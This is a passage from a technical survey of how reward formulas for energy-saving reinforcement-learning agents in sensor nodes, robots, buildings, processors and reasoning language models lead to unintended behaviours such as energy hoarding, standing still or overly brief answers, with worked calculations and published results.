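Rioual and colleagues tried R4, a reward calculated as a product, because a product doesn't require choosing a weight. R4 is largest when the node measures often and the battery is full. But the node used more energy at rest than during a walk, and they concluded that the time between readings affected the reward more than the energy did.

With charge measured as a share of capacity, a node at 80% charge earns about 0.8 points per step for taking a reading every minute, 0.16 for every five minutes, and 0.013 for every hour. Measuring every minute instead of every hour drains about 0.1% more of the battery's capacity per step, which lowers the total of all later rewards by less than 0.005 points when γ = 0.8. The best policy is therefore to take a reading every minute, in every activity.

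Two actions do that, and R4 rewards them almost equally. They differ by 0.047% of capacity per step, while the battery's gradual decline changes the reward for either by far more over the week. The agent's state does not include the charge, so an action it happened to try on a fuller battery looks better. The agent could quite easily end up running the processor at 32 MHz during rest and at 4 MHz during walks, which would produce the reported pattern without R4 giving it a higher reward.

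If the program measured charge in mAh, the cause would be even simpler. An hourly reading would earn B/60, capped at 1. Whenever the battery held more than 60 mAh, all five actions would earn exactly 1 point, and the agent would have no basis for choosing among them.

A similar reward worked well in *RLMan*, an energy manager by Aoudia and colleagues. Its reward multiplies the remaining energy by the packet rate, and its only input is the battery's charge. In simulations with real measurements of indoor light and outdoor wind, it sent almost 70% more packets on average than earlier methods. This suggests that using a product as the reward was not in itself why R4 failed. It doesn't prove that R4 failed because it lacked a battery reading, since the learning algorithm and energy source were also different.

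R5 is the only one of the five rewards that includes the wearer's activity, so it is the only one whose best action can depend on that activity. Rioual and colleagues wanted consumption to match the frequency of motion, M, and the cosine is largest when the difference between the two is zero. But the printed formula uses the change in charge, which is negative when the node consumes energy. Subtracting it from M gives M plus the net drain, and this sum is smallest for the action that uses the least energy, even when the wearer is running.

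With consumption rescaled as before, the harvest left out and M set to 1 for running, the printed formula gives 0.79 for a reading every hour and 0.54 for the action that uses the most energy. If the program counted consumption as a positive number, as the paper's explanation suggests, the values are 0.94 and 1.00, so the action that uses the most energy scores higher. At rest, with M set to 0, the action that uses the least energy scores highest under both versions. The reported behaviour fits the version with positive consumption, so the printed sign is probably a mistake.

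During a run, even the corrected R5 rewards energy consumption itself. Actions 1 and 2 both take a reading every minute, but action 1 uses 29% more current and receives a higher reward because its consumption is closer to the target. The agent would therefore run the processor at top speed to use up energy, without taking any extra readings. Rioual and colleagues point out that R5 does not account for the time between readings, but they still count it among the successful designs.

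Other designers have also rewarded energy use. Murad and colleagues describe a radio system in which Ortiz and colleagues wanted to send as much data as possible but rewarded the total power used for transmission, because the two are correlated. An agent that wasted power on a bad connection would also earn that reward. In both cases energy is a proxy for useful work, as it is in R3, but here the agent earns more by using it.

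### Later designs

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the chest-sensor experiment by October 2026. Murad and colleagues, who compared rewards for a solar node in 2019, credited Rioual and colleagues with discussing the choice of reward at all but noted that they "covered a limited range of design choices". Rioual and colleagues then moved on to a simulated marine buoy and designed two more formulas for it, R6 and R7, which change the balance between measuring and saving energy according to the battery level.

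Later work on wearable nodes has mostly prioritised the value of the device's activity. In *tinyMAN* (2022), the agent decides how much energy the device may use in each time step, and its reward grows with the logarithm of that amount, so each further unit of energy adds less than the one before. The agent is also required to keep an emergency reserve and balance consumption against harvest. Unlike the agent on the chest sensor, this one has the current charge and recent harvest in its state. Its designers can replace the logarithm with any other measure of usefulness, and must do so if using more energy does not produce better data.

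*Adaptive Energy Management for Self-Sustainable Wearables in Mobile Health* (2022) points out that a health monitor must not miss a critical event, such as a fall, while it is recharging. R3 has no term for this drawback of saving energy. The paper's energy manager, AdaEM, predicts the user's activities, the energy they will require and the energy the device will harvest. The researchers tested it on a real wearable prototype that harvested energy from light and motion. This is a stronger test than a simulated week, but AdaEM is a different method, so the results don't show how R1 to R5 would perform.

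A node without a battery can hoard little energy, and the rewards in *MDP-based Energy-aware Task Scheduling for Battery-less IoT* (2025) are nearly the reverse of R3. Sleeping earns 0, and any other task earns a fixed weight multiplied by the probability that the node can complete it safely at its present voltage. A task with a weight of 1 and a 90% chance of success earns 0.9 points. With a 10% chance it would still earn 0.1, and an agent that looked only one step ahead would attempt it and probably lose power. In a second version the designers therefore ignored the rewards at moderate voltages, so that the agent gains nothing by acting too early. In both versions, a higher voltage earns nothing unless the node uses it for a task.

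R3's term still appears, however, in *SADQN-Based Residual Energy-Aware Beamforming for LoRa-Enabled RF Energy Harvesting*, which describes a transmitter that charges sensor nodes in underground mines by radio. The agent steers the beam, and its reward includes the increase in the weakest node's charge, as a share of capacity and without a factor γ. The reward also rises when the agent aims well or lifts the node above a survival threshold, and falls when energy goes to other nodes. The agent's task is to deliver energy, and it controls only the beam, so it cannot raise the charge by making the sensors measure less.

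## Is it better to reward a steady battery or the measurements themselves?

The agent on the chest sensor hoarded energy because R3 rewarded every gain in charge. A designer can prevent this by rewarding the node for keeping its battery near a fixed level, so that it loses points for storing too much energy as well as for using too much. *Adaptive Power Management in Solar Energy Harvesting Sensor Node Using Reinforcement Learning* (Shresthamali, Kondo and Nakamura, 2017) applies this approach to a simulated solar node. Other designers reward the measurements and penalise only an empty battery, and one group tested this in a university building.

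### A target for the battery

Shresthamali and colleagues set the target at 60% of the battery's capacity. Murad and colleagues, who repeated the experiment, report that the original team had calculated this level to be the best. The best level might lie between empty and full because the battery needs both a reserve for sunless periods and room to store new energy. In Murad and colleagues' simulator, the battery holds 40 watt-hours (Wh), the node uses at most 0.5 Wh per hour, and the solar panel produces up to 6 watts. At 60%, the battery could run the node without any sun for two days at full duty cycle, or for ten days at the lowest setting of 20%. The remaining 16 Wh could store the panel's output from almost three hours of full sunshine.

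The reward depends on the distance between the battery's charge and the target:

| Distance from the target | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 500 |
| Up to 1 Wh | 500 − distance/10 |
| More than 1 and up to 5 Wh | 10 − distance/100 |
| More than 5 Wh | −500 |

The agent received this reward at the end of each 24-hour episode. The limits on the left are in watt-hours, but the distances on the right are probably in milliwatt-hours, since the reward would otherwise hardly change within each band. If so, an agent 1 Wh from the target receives 400 points, and one slightly further away receives about 0.

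The agent therefore earns at least 400 points when the battery is between 57.5% and 62.5% full, and loses 500 when it is below 47.5% or above 72.5%. The penalty is the same for a battery at 75% as for an empty one, although the battery at 75% could run the node for another two and a half days.

The same researchers had tried a different formula a few months earlier. In Shresthamali, Kondo and Nakamura (2017), *強化学習を用いた環境発電駆動センサノードの適応的電力制御手法の検討* ("A study of adaptive power control for energy-harvesting sensor nodes using reinforcement learning"), the reward was a product:

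(target − charge) / capacity × (harvest − consumption) / (range of possible harvests)

The reward was positive when the node saved energy while its battery was below the target charge, or spent energy while it was above. The researchers also reduced the reward when the charge was very low.

This product rewards an uneven schedule slightly more than a steady one. Suppose the panel supplies 300 milliwatt-hours every hour. A node that uses exactly 300 earns nothing, because the second factor is zero. A node that starts 100 above the target and alternates between using 500 and 100 crosses the target every hour. It spends energy when above the target and saves when below, so it earns a positive reward each time. With the published settings, this is only about 0.0003 points per hour, but the node can keep earning it as long as the sun shines.

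A battery target is attractive mainly because it applies to any device, so a soil sensor and a traffic counter could use the same formula. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Optimization in Energy Harvesting Wireless Sensor Nodes* (Shresthamali, 2020) presents such a reward as a way to keep the details of each application out of the problem. The 2017 paper reports that, in simulation, the trained agent adapted to changes in weather, climate, hardware and battery wear without emptying or overcharging the battery. But energy neutrality determines how much energy a node may spend without determining how it should use that energy, so the final part of Shresthamali's thesis adds separate objectives for tasks such as sensing, processing and communication.

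### Why the duty cycle swings

Murad and colleagues trained 20 agents with PPO and 20 with SARSA, the algorithm that Shresthamali and colleagues had used. SARSA resembles Q-learning, but it updates its estimates using the action the agent takes next rather than the best action in the table. Each agent chose a duty cycle of 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% every hour. All 40 agents learned from Tokyo solar data for 2010 and ran on the data for 2011.

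Over the whole year, the average PPO agent kept the battery considerably closer to the target than the best SARSA agent did. In one week of February, PPO typically deviated from the target by 5.43% and SARSA by 5.59%. The best possible schedule, calculated from the exact future sunshine, deviated by 4.17%.

Under both algorithms, however, the duty cycle often jumped between its highest and lowest values. This is a poor way to observe soil moisture, air temperature or similar quantities, because engineers usually want evenly spaced measurements of them. A better learning algorithm did not remove the problem, because the reward does not depend on how evenly the node measures.

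A node that runs at 60% for 24 hours uses 24 × 0.3 = 7.2 Wh. One that alternates between 100% and 20% uses 12 × 0.5 + 12 × 0.1 = 7.2 Wh. If both get the same sunshine and neither battery becomes full or empty, the nodes end the day with the same charge and earn the same reward. Rewarding the agent every hour would make little difference, since the two charges are at most 0.2 Wh apart. Within a band, this gap changes the reward by at most 20 points.

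This explains why the agents had no reason to avoid jumps, but not why they preferred the extremes. They were probably correcting for the weather. In an hour of full sun, the panel can deliver twelve times the energy the node can use, so a bright morning may lift the battery far above the target. Running at 100% is then the fastest way to bring it back down, and running at 20% is the fastest way to bring it back up after a dark day.

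### Paying for the duty cycle

Murad and colleagues then replaced the battery target with a reward closer to the purpose of the node:

D − ζ(D − D′)² while the battery has charge, and −F when it is empty

Here D is the duty cycle, D′ is the duty cycle in the previous hour, ζ (zeta) sets the penalty for changes, and F is the penalty for a power failure. The agent can now choose any duty cycle from 0 to 100% and use the whole battery. Before a sunny day, for example, it can run the charge down to 20% to take extra measurements. Under the old reward, it would have lost 500 points for doing so.

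Because the change in D is squared, one large jump brings a bigger penalty than several small steps with the same total. If D is in per cent, as the published results suggest, and ζ is 0.1, a jump from 20% to 100% reduces the reward by 0.1 × 80² = 640, which is more than the node receives in six hours at full duty cycle. Eight steps of 10 percentage points reduce it by only 80 in total.

Without this penalty, the new reward would favour smooth schedules no more than the old one. Twenty-four hours at 60% earn 1,440 points, and so do twelve hours at 100% plus twelve at 20%. The smoother schedules therefore come from the penalty, not from rewarding measurement instead of the battery level. Murad and colleagues did not test the old reward with the same penalty, so their experiment does not show which reward would work better if both discouraged jumps.

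They trained more than 300 agents with different values of ζ and different learning settings, and published yearly results for four of them:

| ζ | Power failures in the year | Average hourly change in duty cycle | Energy used, as a share of the maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 23 | 25.6 | 98% |
| 0.01 | 17 | 12 | 95% |
| 0.05 | 14 | 9.7 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 11 | 2.5 | 77% |

At ζ = 0.001, the duty cycle still swung between its extremes. Raising ζ to 0.05 cut the average change by more than half and prevented nine power failures, but lowered energy use by 4 percentage points. Raising it further to 0.1 prevented only three more failures and lowered energy use by another 17 points. At that setting, the penalty meant to prevent the swings led to another unintended behaviour, in which the agent kept its duty cycle constant and left energy unused on sunny days.

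The constant duty cycle is probably not the best policy even at ζ = 0.1. Raising the duty cycle by 1 percentage point subtracts 0.1 points once and then adds 1 point every hour. An agent that gradually increased its duty cycle at the start of a sunny spell would quickly regain the lost points.

PPO may have failed to find this policy because it explores by choosing at random around a preferred value. If those choices have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, they reduce the reward by an average of 20 points per hour at ζ = 0.1, but only 0.2 at ζ = 0.001. The agent can avoid this loss by narrowing its choices, and may do so before it discovers that slow changes lead to more reward. If so, the designer could start with a small ζ and raise it during training, as with the energy penalty for the untrained delivery robot.

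SARSA did poorly with the new reward. Its agents used little energy and still changed their duty cycle a lot. This fits Murad and colleagues' view that older algorithms work better with indirect rewards such as the battery target.

A different reward for measurement could favour moderate duty cycles without penalising changes. If the reward were the logarithm of energy use, as in tinyMAN, 24 hours at 60% would earn about 98 points and the alternating schedule about 91. Such a reward makes sense when the first few measurements in an hour are worth more than later ones. However, the total doesn't depend on the order of the hours, so a designer who objects to abrupt changes in themselves would still need the penalty.

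### ACES: paying for frequent readings in a real building

Murad and colleagues tested their agents only in simulation. A group led by Francesco Fraternali at the University of California, San Diego, used a similar reward for real indoor nodes. Their node, Pible, has a small solar panel and stores energy in a supercapacitor, which charges quickly but holds much less energy than a battery of similar size. When the supercapacitor runs out, the node may send nothing for hours.

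In *Scaling Configuration of Energy Harvesting Sensors with Reinforcement Learning*, Fraternali, Balaji and Gupta (2018) had an agent decide every 15 minutes how often a sensor node should take readings. The agent earns 0 points for a reading every 15 minutes, 1 point for one every 5 minutes, 2 points for one every minute and 3 points for one every 15 seconds. It loses 300 points if the node runs out of energy. They chose 300 because the agent makes 96 decisions a day and so can earn at most 96 × 3 = 288 points.

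This scale favours regular measurement. An agent that takes a reading every minute for half an hour earns 4 points for 30 readings. If it switches from 15-second to 15-minute intervals halfway through, it earns only 3 points for 61 readings. The designer has therefore chosen even coverage over more data, although the formula doesn't explicitly penalise changing the interval.

The calculation behind the 300-point penalty ignores discounting. With the group's discount factor of 0.99, a full day of 15-second readings is worth about 186 points at the start of the day, while a 300-point penalty in the last step counts as a loss of only about 115. An agent that ran at full speed and emptied the supercapacitor at the very end would therefore net about 70 points, more than the 62 it would earn by taking a reading every five minutes all day. It could usually do better by slowing down before the charge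 ran out, so the error would not necessarily lead to a dead node, but the penalty is weaker than the designers intended.

The 2018 results came from simulations based on three months of light measurements from five real nodes. When the researchers trained a new policy once a day, the simulated nodes took an average of 2.6 days to become operational. Training more often at the beginning avoided the early failures.

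In *ACES*, Fraternali, Balaji and colleagues (2019) then tested the same reward in their department's building, with nodes near windows and doors, in offices, conference rooms and corridors, and on staircases.

| Test | Nodes | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light readings, with policies trained on 15 days of earlier data | 5 | 31 days | Average interval between 35 and 136 seconds; no node ran empty |
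| Light readings, with no earlier data and new training every day | 5 | 15 days | Two nodes ran empty in the first days |
| The same, with larger supercapacitors | 10 | 15 days | No node ran empty |
| Motion detection and light readings | 45 | 2 weeks | Nodes detected 86% of motion events on average |

In the first test, the node by the window took readings more often than a battery-powered node with a fixed interval of one minute. The node by the door took fewer than half as many. Both results are reasonable, since there was much more light at the window.

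For motion detection, the node stays awake until someone moves, reports the event and then sleeps for the interval the agent has chosen, missing anything that happens in that time. The nodes by the windows detected 99% of the events that battery-powered sensors detected, while those on staircases and corridors detected only 73%. People passed through the corridors almost continuously, and there was less light to supply the energy for shorter sleep.

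The tests also revealed problems that the simulator did not include. Three of the 45 motion nodes had faulty hardware. Another, in a conference room, had no energy for about a day after the room had stayed dark for several days. Three nodes died during a four-day network failure because they depended on a server to choose their actions. On average, nodes lost their connection once every 20 packets, and reconnecting used extra energy.

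### Ember: paying for detected events

ACES rewards a motion sensor for short periods of sleep even if nobody passes. *Ember* (Fraternali, Balaji and colleagues, 2020) instead rewards the detection of events. The agent earns 0.01 points for each event it detects and loses 1 point if the node runs out of energy, so one failure cancels the reward from 100 events. Every hour, it decides whether to switch on the motion sensor and whether to switch on the sensors for temperature, humidity, pressure and light. Events include a person moving, a temperature change of 0.1 °C and a light change of 50 lux.

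In simulations of an office over 20 days, agents detected 94.9% of events with a reward of 0.01 and 93.3% with 0.1. The agents with the larger reward ended with a lower voltage in the supercapacitor, while those with 0.01 ended with a higher one. With a reward of 0.001, detection fell to 68.5% and the voltage also fell. This suggests that the agents had learned poorly, rather than become too cautious because the penalty for a failure now equalled the reward for 1,000 events.

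Rewarding detected events creates another difficulty, because a node cannot detect an event while its sensor is off. An agent that always sleeps in the evening receives no evidence that anything happens then. A battery target avoids this problem because the node can measure its charge at any time. To gather the missing evidence, Fraternali and colleagues forced the sensors to stay on for part of the day whenever there was enough charge, and moved this period from day to day. In simulation, detection rose from 74% in the first week to 89% after three weeks. Without this period, it rose from 59% to 78%.

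They also compared Ember with the approach used in ACES, which maximises the time the sensors are on. They trained both with PPO and simulated the same 14 days in an office. The ACES approach detected 59.6% of events and ran empty once, while Ember detected 76.2% and never ran empty. Ember detected 67.4% without the extra hours in a closely related simulation, so on these figures the extra hours account for some of the gain and rewarding events for roughly half. This is the most direct comparison of two rewards among the systems described here, but both reward measurement, so it does not test a battery target.

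The group then ran 40 Ember nodes in the building for ten days, and none ran out of energy. With the extra hours, the nodes detected 78.1% of events in offices, 87.3% on stairs and in corridors, and 92% near doors. Without the extra hours, they detected 70.4%, 74.5% and 76.2% respectively.

Many of the events that Ember missed were the first or last of the day. An isolated event at seven in the morning earns the agent the same 0.01 points as one of dozens at noon, so the agent earns most by switching on when events are frequent. But detecting the first arrival and the last departure is especially important for controlling heating or lighting. Fraternali and colleagues suggest rewarding these events more.

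ACES detected 99% of the first motion events in the morning, although it was not rewarded for detecting them. Its nodes kept their motion sensors ready through the night, whereas Ember's could switch them off. The comparison is loose because the test conditions differed and Ember also counted changes in temperature and light. Still, it shows how a reward closer to the application can lead to worse results on the part that matters most.

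### What the building showed that the simulator could not

Fraternali and colleagues report that detection in offices fell from 95% in simulation to 78% in the building. They attribute this partly to the pandemic, which had closed the building and left it with fewer people, less light and less regular patterns of activity. The real test was also shorter, so the agents had less time to learn.

The two figures also come from different kinds of training. The 95% is for agents that had earlier recordings of events from battery-powered sensors, and the 78% is for agents that had to discover the events themselves. Without recordings, the simulated office nodes detected 76.2% of events, slightly fewer than the real ones. With recordings, a real office node detected up to 94.7%. When the kind of training is the same, there is no clear drop from simulation to reality, although the pandemic may have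 made the real task harder in ways these averages don't show.

Simulation is better for choosing between rewards because the researcher can replay the same light and events for each agent, whereas in a building even two nodes side by side receive slightly different light. The deployments tested whether the learned policies could cope with faulty hardware, lost connections and rooms that stayed dark. They provide good evidence that rewarding measurement can work outside a simulator, but not that it works better than rewarding a battery target, since Fraternali and colleagues installed no nodes with a battery target for comparison.

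To check whether ACES kept the supercapacitors steady, its developers picked one node at random from each of five types of location and compared its voltage at midnight on two consecutive days. In four of the five, the voltage changed by no more than 1 percentage point, although the agents earned no reward for keeping it steady. In the conference room it rose from 93% to 100% of the maximum, so that node could have taken more readings. Two nights are too few to establish long-term energy neutrality, but the four steady nodes had settled at different levels, from about 67% by the door to 91% on the stairs, without a designer having to choose a target for each one.

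## Do energy rewards cause the same problems in robots, buildings and computers?

Under R3, the agent on the chest sensor earned no reward for readings, whereas designers of robots, heating systems and processors usually reward the work as well as the energy saving. The reward for work can keep these systems working, but it has to outweigh the energy penalty, and the agent has to discover it during training.

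### Gaits that emerge from saving energy

Legged robots provide the best evidence that an energy penalty can improve behaviour. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, trained a simulated A1, a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kilograms, to move at a target speed. They did not tell it how to place its feet. The reward at each step was

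20v* − 20|v − v*| − u² − ω² − 0.04P

where v* is the target speed, v the forward speed, u the sideways speed, ω the turning speed and P the mechanical power of the twelve motors. The first term is a bonus for staying upright.

A separate policy was trained for each of three speeds, and a different gait emerged at each. The policies were compared with a conventional controller that does not directly minimise energy.

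| Target speed | Gait | Energy per metre, learned | Energy per metre, conventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | Walk | 30.7 | 87.0 |
| 0.9 m/s | Trot | 41.2 | 77.2 |
| 1.5 m/s | Bounce | 90.7 | 93.9 |

A real A1 used the same gaits, but at the highest target speed it ran too fast, reaching 1.7 m/s. When Fu and colleagues removed the energy term, the simulated robots tapped the ground at high frequency, which could burn out real motors. Even with the energy term, all ten runs on perfectly flat training ground produced unstable gaits, so the researchers trained the robots on slightly uneven ground.

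The formula also explains why the robots did not end up standing still. A stationary robot earns 20v* − 20v* = 0 points. If the energy figures are in joules, a robot walking at exactly 0.375 m/s uses about 11.5 watts and earns 7.5 − 0.46, or about 7 points per step. The energy weight would have to rise from 0.04 to 0.65 before standing still scored better than this walk, and to 0.22 before it scored better than the bounce. The robots did stand still around the 500th of 15,000 training rounds, but then began to move.

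*Sim-to-Real* (2018) used an even simpler reward for Minitaur, another four-legged robot: the distance travelled in metres minus 0.008 times the energy used. Running earns more than standing still as long as the robot uses less than 125 joules per metre. The designers did not tune the energy weight, because they found learning worked over a wide range of values.

### When a robot stands still

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, wanted a single policy for all speeds. They trained a Go1, a robot similar to the A1, with the reward

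(tracking + α · exp[−P / (1000|v| + 500|ω|)]) · exp(−other penalties)

The tracking term is largest when the robot moves at the commanded speed. The exponential next to α is close to 1 when the robot uses little energy for the distance it covers. With α = 0, the robot bounced at every speed. With α = 1, it walked at low speeds and trotted at higher ones. It also followed a curved path more accurately. With α = 1.5, it stopped moving whenever the commanded speed exceeded 1.9 m/s.

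In this measured case, an energy reward makes a robot stand still, but the energy term alone probably does not make standing still the best policy. If the program counts a stationary robot as perfectly economical, the robot earns 1.5 points for standing still and 1 + 1.5 × economy for running at the commanded speed, leaving out turning, which is the same in both cases. Standing still then earns more only if running uses more than 1,100 joules per metre, twelve times what Fu and colleagues' robot used at its highest speed.

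The other penalties may have been decisive, since they multiply the whole reward and are probably larger when the robot runs. The robot may also have been stuck in a local optimum. The tracking term for forward speed is exp[−(v − v*)²/0.25], so at a command of 2 m/s a robot that speeds up from 0 to 1 m/s gains less than 0.02 points. It has to run at almost full speed before running raises its total reward.

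Energy savings can also come at a gradual cost. Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, varied the weight of a power penalty and tested each policy in simulation at a commanded speed of 1.5 m/s:

| Energy weight | Average power | Speed error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.7 W | 0.079 m/s |
| 1 | 13.7 W | 0.092 m/s |
| 3 | 11.0 W | 0.141 m/s |
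| 10 | 7.7 W | 0.198 m/s |
| 20 | 5.5 W | 0.275 m/s |

They considered weights of 3 to 4 attractive, because the robot then used about 40% less power and followed its commands only slightly less accurately. They also write that training fails at weights above 10, so the last row is less reliable than the others.

Aractingi and colleagues warn that a robot may learn to stand still because this minimises several penalties at once. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) describes the same outcome for an A1 robot with ten reward terms, which "learns to stay in place" if the full penalties apply from the start. Neither group reports how often this happened. Both avoided it by starting with small penalties and increasing them during training. The robots kept walking after the penalties reached full strength, so the final reward must have favoured walking, and the robots that stood still had failed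 to learn this.

A robot can also postpone the work. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a legged robot earned its main reward for being at a target when time ran out, and was penalised at each step, more heavily while walking. It learned to wait until the last moment and then sprint. Discounting favours this delay because later penalties count for less. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1 point per step for 100 steps of walking totals about 63 points if the robot walks at the start of a 500-step attempt, but only about 1 point if it walks at the end. The designers did not want the sprint, so they added a small penalty for waiting far from the target.

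### Heating, cooling and comfort

For buildings, where the cost of energy belongs in the task reward, Mulero Martínez, Arregi Goikolea and colleagues, in *Designing a generalised reward for Building Energy Management Reinforcement Learning agents*, propose the reward

R = βC − (1 − β)E

where C is comfort, E is energy consumption and β expresses how much the user is willing to pay for comfort. At β = 0, the agent has no reason to heat or cool at all. They did not test the formula, but *A Comparison of Classical and Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for HVAC Control* (2023) tested the effect of such a weight on a DQN agent. (HVAC stands for heating, ventilation and air conditioning.) Raising the energy weight to 0.75 reduced consumption, but the temperature often left the comfort zone. Lowering it to 0.25 had the opposite effect.

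How gradually comfort declines depends on how the designer measures discomfort. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) uses

r = −ωλ_E P − (1 − ω)λ_T Σc(T)

where P is the power used, λ_E and λ_T are scaling constants, and c(T) is the number of degrees by which each of eight zones lies outside the range from 20 to 26 °C. Take a single room in winter, set both constants to 1, and suppose that keeping the room one degree warmer takes an extra 0.25 kilowatts. Each degree below 20 then loses 1 − ω points, and heating it away loses 0.25ω. At ω = 0.5, the agent does best to heat the room to 20 °C. At ω = 0.9, it does best to leave the heating off, however cold the room gets.

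The change comes at ω = 0.8, and no weight makes 18 °C the best steady temperature, because each further degree of cold adds the same penalty. If the designer squared the deviation, the agent would let the room cool a little and then hold it there. In a real building, the decline would be more gradual even with the linear penalty, because rooms differ in how much energy they need. The agent would stop heating the draughtiest rooms first, just as the delivery robot first stopped delivering the most distant parcels.

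In other experiments, changing a weight didn't always have the expected effect. *Energy Optimization for HVAC Systems in Multi-VAV Open Offices* (2023) simulated an open-plan office and found that raising the comfort factor from 1 to 10 reduced both comfort violations and energy savings. Raising the energy factor alone made little difference, but raising both factors equally changed the results. In a reward with only these two terms, that would just multiply every reward by the same number. However, the designers also wanted smooth operation, so raising both factors may have made smoothness count for less. The learning algorithm may also have been sensitive to the size of the rewards.

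In *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (2024), one agent in a simulated building in cold weather kept the rooms more comfortable when comfort had a higher weight in its reward, and it used little extra energy. In two other cases, a comfort weight of 75% led to fewer comfort violations than a weight of 100%. Imperfect learning must explain these two results, because at 100% the reward depends only on comfort, and an agent that found the best policy would do at least as well as one trained at 75%.

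Cold rooms are unwanted if people are in them and the owner would gladly pay for more heating. Turning the heating off is useful in an empty building, and Mulero Martínez and colleagues recommend removing the comfort term then. They also warn that a long absence can cause frost, condensation or mould. Neither term in their formula covers that damage, so they suggest a separate rule to keep the building above a minimum temperature.

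### Slower processors and missed deadlines

Lowering a processor's frequency and voltage usually makes a calculation use less energy but take more time. Engineers call this dynamic voltage and frequency scaling, or DVFS. The saving is harmless if the result still arrives by the time the user needs it.

*Energy-Efficient Computation with DVFS using Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Task Systems* (2024) averages two quantities in its reward: the time spent at low frequencies, with lower frequencies counting for more, and the utilisation of the processor. Both rise when the processor slows down. For example, a job that occupies the processor for 40% of the time at full speed would occupy it for about 80% at half speed. The only part of the reward that discourages running slowly is a penalty for missed deadlines, which reduces the reward according to the average overrun and sets it to 0 if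 the overrun exceeds a threshold.

Below the threshold, the agent may still earn a higher reward by finishing tasks late. Suppose that, before any penalty, it would earn 0.9 at a frequency that makes tasks 5% late and 0.6 at one that keeps them on time. If the program reduces the reward in proportion to the overrun, the late schedule still earns more, at about 0.86. A slight delay may be acceptable in a video player but not in a brake controller.

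*ZeroDVFS* (2026) bases its reward only on energy, total run time and temperature, and leaves out deadlines. Suppose a job takes 0.5 seconds and 2 joules at high frequency, or 0.7 seconds and 1 joule at low frequency. If the reward deducts 1 point per second and 1 per joule, the agent loses 2.5 points at high frequency and 1.7 at low frequency, so low frequency scores better. Choosing it halves the energy and meets a deadline of 1 second but misses a deadline of 0.6 seconds, and the agent receives the same reward in both cases.

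ZeroDVFS uses a language model to describe each program, and the paper warns that a wrong description could lead the agent to choose too low a frequency and miss a deadline. This is a plausible prediction, not an experimental result. Measured cases of deadlines missed because of a reward for low power are hard to find.

*CPU frequency scheduling of real-time applications on embedded devices* (2023), however, reports a favourable result. The agent received the deadline as a single number, such as 0.6 seconds for a face-recognition program. Although it had only two frequencies, it learned to combine them to meet different deadlines.

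### The defender that parked beside its flag

In *Reward Shaping for Improved Learning in Real-time Strategy Game Play*, Kliem and Dasgupta (2023) rewarded energy-saving actions in a simulated game of capture the flag between two marine robots. The attacker tries to take a flag from the defender's base and carry it home, and the defender tries to tag the attacker first. The defender trained with PPO and earned 100 points for tagging the attacker before it took the flag, or 50 for tagging it afterwards.

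The energy reward added 0.5 points at each step if the defender remained stopped and 0.4 if it repeated another action, such as holding the same speed and heading. It deducted 0.5 points for a change of speed or direction. The published settings contain a double minus that would turn this deduction into a bonus, but the text clearly describes a penalty. This is not potential-based shaping, because the defender keeps these points.

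The defender did choose to stop much more often, and its score against a skilled attacker fell by about 50 to 60%. It parked close to its own flag, let the attacker take it and then tagged the attacker on the way out. The defender loses 1 point when the attacker takes the flag and gains 1 for the late tag, so the exchange earns nothing, while an early tag earns 2 points.

Kliem and Dasgupta nevertheless conclude that the reward saved energy "without significantly degrading the player's performance", which is hard to reconcile with the loss of half the score. The defender could still retrieve the flag while hardly moving, and a designer of real boats might accept a lower score for longer battery life. But Kliem and Dasgupta counted actions and did not report the energy saved, so readers cannot tell whether the saving was worth the lower score.

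By a rough calculation, the small rewards could compete with a tag. Suppose the defender chases the attacker for 50 steps and changes course at every one. With the published discount factor of 0.99, it falls about 40 points behind a defender that stands still. An early tag at the end of the chase is worth about 61 points when discounted to the start, so the chase has to succeed about two times in three to recover the loss, which is difficult against an attacker that dodges. The calculation leaves out what the defender loses if the attacker takes the flag, which favours chasing, and what it can earn from a late tag if it waits.

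The energy reward had little effect against a simpler attacker that always followed the same path, because the defender's best strategy was already to stop on that path and wait. Kliem and Dasgupta also found that adjusting the energy reward made the defender move more and recover some of the score it had lost against the skilled attacker, but it also used more energy.

### Language models that answer too briefly

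A language model produces its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token takes computation. Models that reason at length before answering can use thousands of tokens on one problem, so developers often add a reward for brevity. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a common version, in which a correct answer earns 1 point minus a small amount per token and a wrong answer earns 0. It notes that mixing the two goals this way often makes the model less accurate.

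Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, on mathematical problems. A correct answer earned 1 point plus a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity. In some versions, the model also lost points for long wrong answers, with a weight β. After 1,200 training steps, they obtained these results on a test called MATH-500:

| Version | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
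|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| Brevity bonus for correct answers only, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| The same, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| Wrong answers also penalised, β = 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| Wrong answers also penalised, β = 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

The first run with the bonus alone was arguably useful, since it used 59% fewer tokens and lost 4.4 percentage points of accuracy. In the other three runs, and in one with β = 0.05, the model cut its reasoning so short that it could no longer solve many of the problems. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) describes the same pattern, in which accuracy collapses once answers become shorter than the model needs.

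The reward still favoured accuracy, although the result looks like that of the delivery robot with too heavy an energy penalty. Apart from a fixed bonus for correct formatting, a right answer earned between 1 and 1.3 points and a wrong one at most 0. On the test problems, the original model would therefore have averaged at least 0.888 points, and the model from the second run at most 0.596 × 1.3 = 0.77. Training had lowered the average reward it was supposed to raise.

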